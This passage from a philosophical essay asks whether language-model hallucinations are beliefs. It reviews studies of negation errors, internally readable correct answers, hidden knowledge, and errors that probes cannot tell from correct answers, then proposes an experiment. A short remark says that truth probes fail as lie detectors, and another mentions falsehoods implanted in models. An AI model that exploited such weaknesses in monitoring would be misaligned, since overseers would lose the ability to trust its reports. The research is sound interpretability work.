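All these tests, except those on factual questions, are about things the model had reason to be unsure of, such as whether a patient was ill. A confident answer that we know to be false would be the closest comparison with a delusion.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fitted two similar scientists and a further fact that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example, a model must say whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Without web search, versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist in 2.5 to 37 per cent of cases. The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately, and many of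 the wrong answers came from models that got those facts right.

A model might therefore say that Einstein formulated special relativity and also that the physicist who did not formulate it was Einstein. Hu and colleagues think that training text links Einstein with relativity so often that the association outweighs the word "not". They found similar errors in everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there. On 500 questions of this kind, the error rate ranged from 3.6 per cent for Gemini to 36.4 per cent for DeepSeek.

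These models have the facts but fail to connect them, much like David Lewis with his street and his railway. It would be misleading to say that such a model believes Einstein did not formulate relativity, since it gives the correct answer when asked. We also don't need to suppose that it is imagining anything. We could test whether the error is like a delusion by showing the model its own correct answers. If it had only failed to connect them, it should change its choice at once, whereas a patient with a delusion would be more likely to explain them away.

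### Correct answers that stay inside

A language model computes each word in many layers, and researchers can estimate which word it would produce if the computation stopped partway. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) made this estimate for questions that eight small models had answered incorrectly. They counted the correct answer as readable if its first chunk scored higher in the middle layers than the first chunks of several other answers of the same type, such as other cities.

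The correct answer could be read with the simplest method in 23 to 42 per cent of the failures, depending on the model. Two other methods gave 33 to 43 per cent and 27 to 31 per cent. A control trained on random labels gave 10 to 15 per cent, so some of these cases are probably accidental. The three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of the failures.

Ruscio and Thompson also found pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, one of which the model answered correctly and the other wrongly. When they copied the activity at a late layer from the correct run into the wrong one, the answer began correctly in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. When they copied it from a different question, this happened in at most 12 per cent. This suggests that recoverable errors, which some rewording corrects, are often failures to produce an answer that the model can otherwise reach.

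A correct answer that can be read from a model's internal states does not show that the model secretly knows the truth and disbelieves what it says. Failures with readable answers were no easier to repair than the others. When the researchers raised the final support for the correct answer to the level typical of the model's successes, the model began correctly in 83 to 92 per cent of all failures but gave a fully correct answer in only 30 to 38 per cent. They warn against treating readability as a belief state. Similarly, a man who hesitates between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia and finally says Sydney has had the right answer in mind, but he may still believe the wrong one. If he remains torn, he is in between believing it and not believing it.

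In more extreme cases, a model almost never produces an answer that it can recognise. *Inside-Out* (2025) defines hidden knowledge as knowledge that a model encodes but does not express, and tests for it by checking whether a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The researchers had models answer each question 1,000 times, and for 56 per cent of the questions every answer was wrong. For some of these questions, the model's internal ranking still favoured the correct answer. A model may therefore have some grasp of the truth even when no rewording corrects its error. Similarly, a person may give the wrong name and then recognise the right one, which they could never have recalled. We would not say that they disbelieved the wrong name when they gave it.

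### False answers that look true inside

If a model's internal activity marked its falsehoods as false, we might conclude that it did not believe them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the activity mostly reflects whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the answer is true.

Researchers had two small models complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as a person's name followed by "was born in the city of". They then blocked information from the name from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more for a wrong answer than it did on average for correct answers, the error depended on what the model had learned about the person, and they called it an associated hallucination. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations, such as "Portland" as the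 birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model had learned nothing.

A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is probably relying on how often its training text mentions the two together. The same link would help it say correctly where he taught law. (The paper's own example of a correct answer, that he studied in Chicago, is an error of just this kind, because he studied elsewhere.)

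The researchers then tested how well various signals separated wrong answers from right ones. For Llama 3 8B, the table gives the chance that a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activity at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
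| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The associated errors were close to indistinguishable from correct answers. Training the model to decline the questions that produced them was also hard. After training, it refused 82 per cent of new questions that produced unassociated errors, but only 33 per cent of those that produced associated ones.

This supports the belief reading for associated errors. If a model's correct statement about Obama expresses a belief, it is hard to deny that its false one does too, when it produces both in the same way. Unassociated errors look more like guesses, and there is little reason to think the model has any belief about where Brenda Johnston was born. The argument is weaker against the view that the model is imagining, because the study did not record the model's activity while it was writing fiction. The way the researchers selected associated errors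 also partly explains their similarity to correct answers, since they chose errors that depend on the name as correct answers do. However, they found the similarity again when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

The result also makes it harder to use probes as lie detectors. The standard probe in the work on belief depth classified falsehoods as true even when the model abandoned them under questioning. It may only have been detecting that the model had a ready answer.

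Other internal signals do reflect errors but seem to have little effect. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, but they could not predict which altered problems the model would get wrong. The models' stated confidence was no better a predictor, because it clustered at two values with similar error rates. On theories that define belief by its effects, a signal like this would count as a doubt only if it made the model check the step, lower its confidence or change its answer.

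### Testing known falsehoods

Smolin and Wilder tested decisions but not settled falsehoods. The studies of internal activity examined false answers without testing how the models would act on them. One experiment could examine both decisions and internal activity for the same settled falsehoods. Researchers would first collect false answers, such as "Arctic fox", that a capable model gave every time they reworded the question in a new conversation. They would match each with a true answer that the model gave just as regularly.

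They would then set tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it. The model might design the booklet about Greenland, mark a pupil's answer of "polar bear", and decide whether to look the animal up before printing 10,000 copies. Slocum and colleagues did much the same for falsehoods they had implanted in models, but a model may hold those differently from the mistakes it picks up in ordinary training. They should set some tasks in the same conversation as the false statement and others in a new one, to separate a real conflict between what the model says and does from a difference between two conversations.

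With enough tasks for each claim, the researchers could fit a single degree of belief, as Smolin and Wilder did, and test whether it predicted the model's conduct as well for the false claims as for the true ones. If it did, even when a mistake would matter, that would be strong evidence that the model believed the false claims. If the model used the fox in the booklet but named the polar bear whenever an error would matter, its behavior would look more like imagining or role play. If it relied on the fox in some kinds of task and not in others, whatever the stakes, Schwitzgebel's in-between description would fit best.

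Finally, the researchers would show the model good evidence in the same conversation and repeat the tasks. A model that had believed the falsehood and accepted the correction should change both its answer and its marking. If it now said "polar bear" but still marked the pupil's correct answer wrong, its statements and actions would conflict, as they did in Bleuler's patients, but here the statements would be true and the actions would follow the falsehood.
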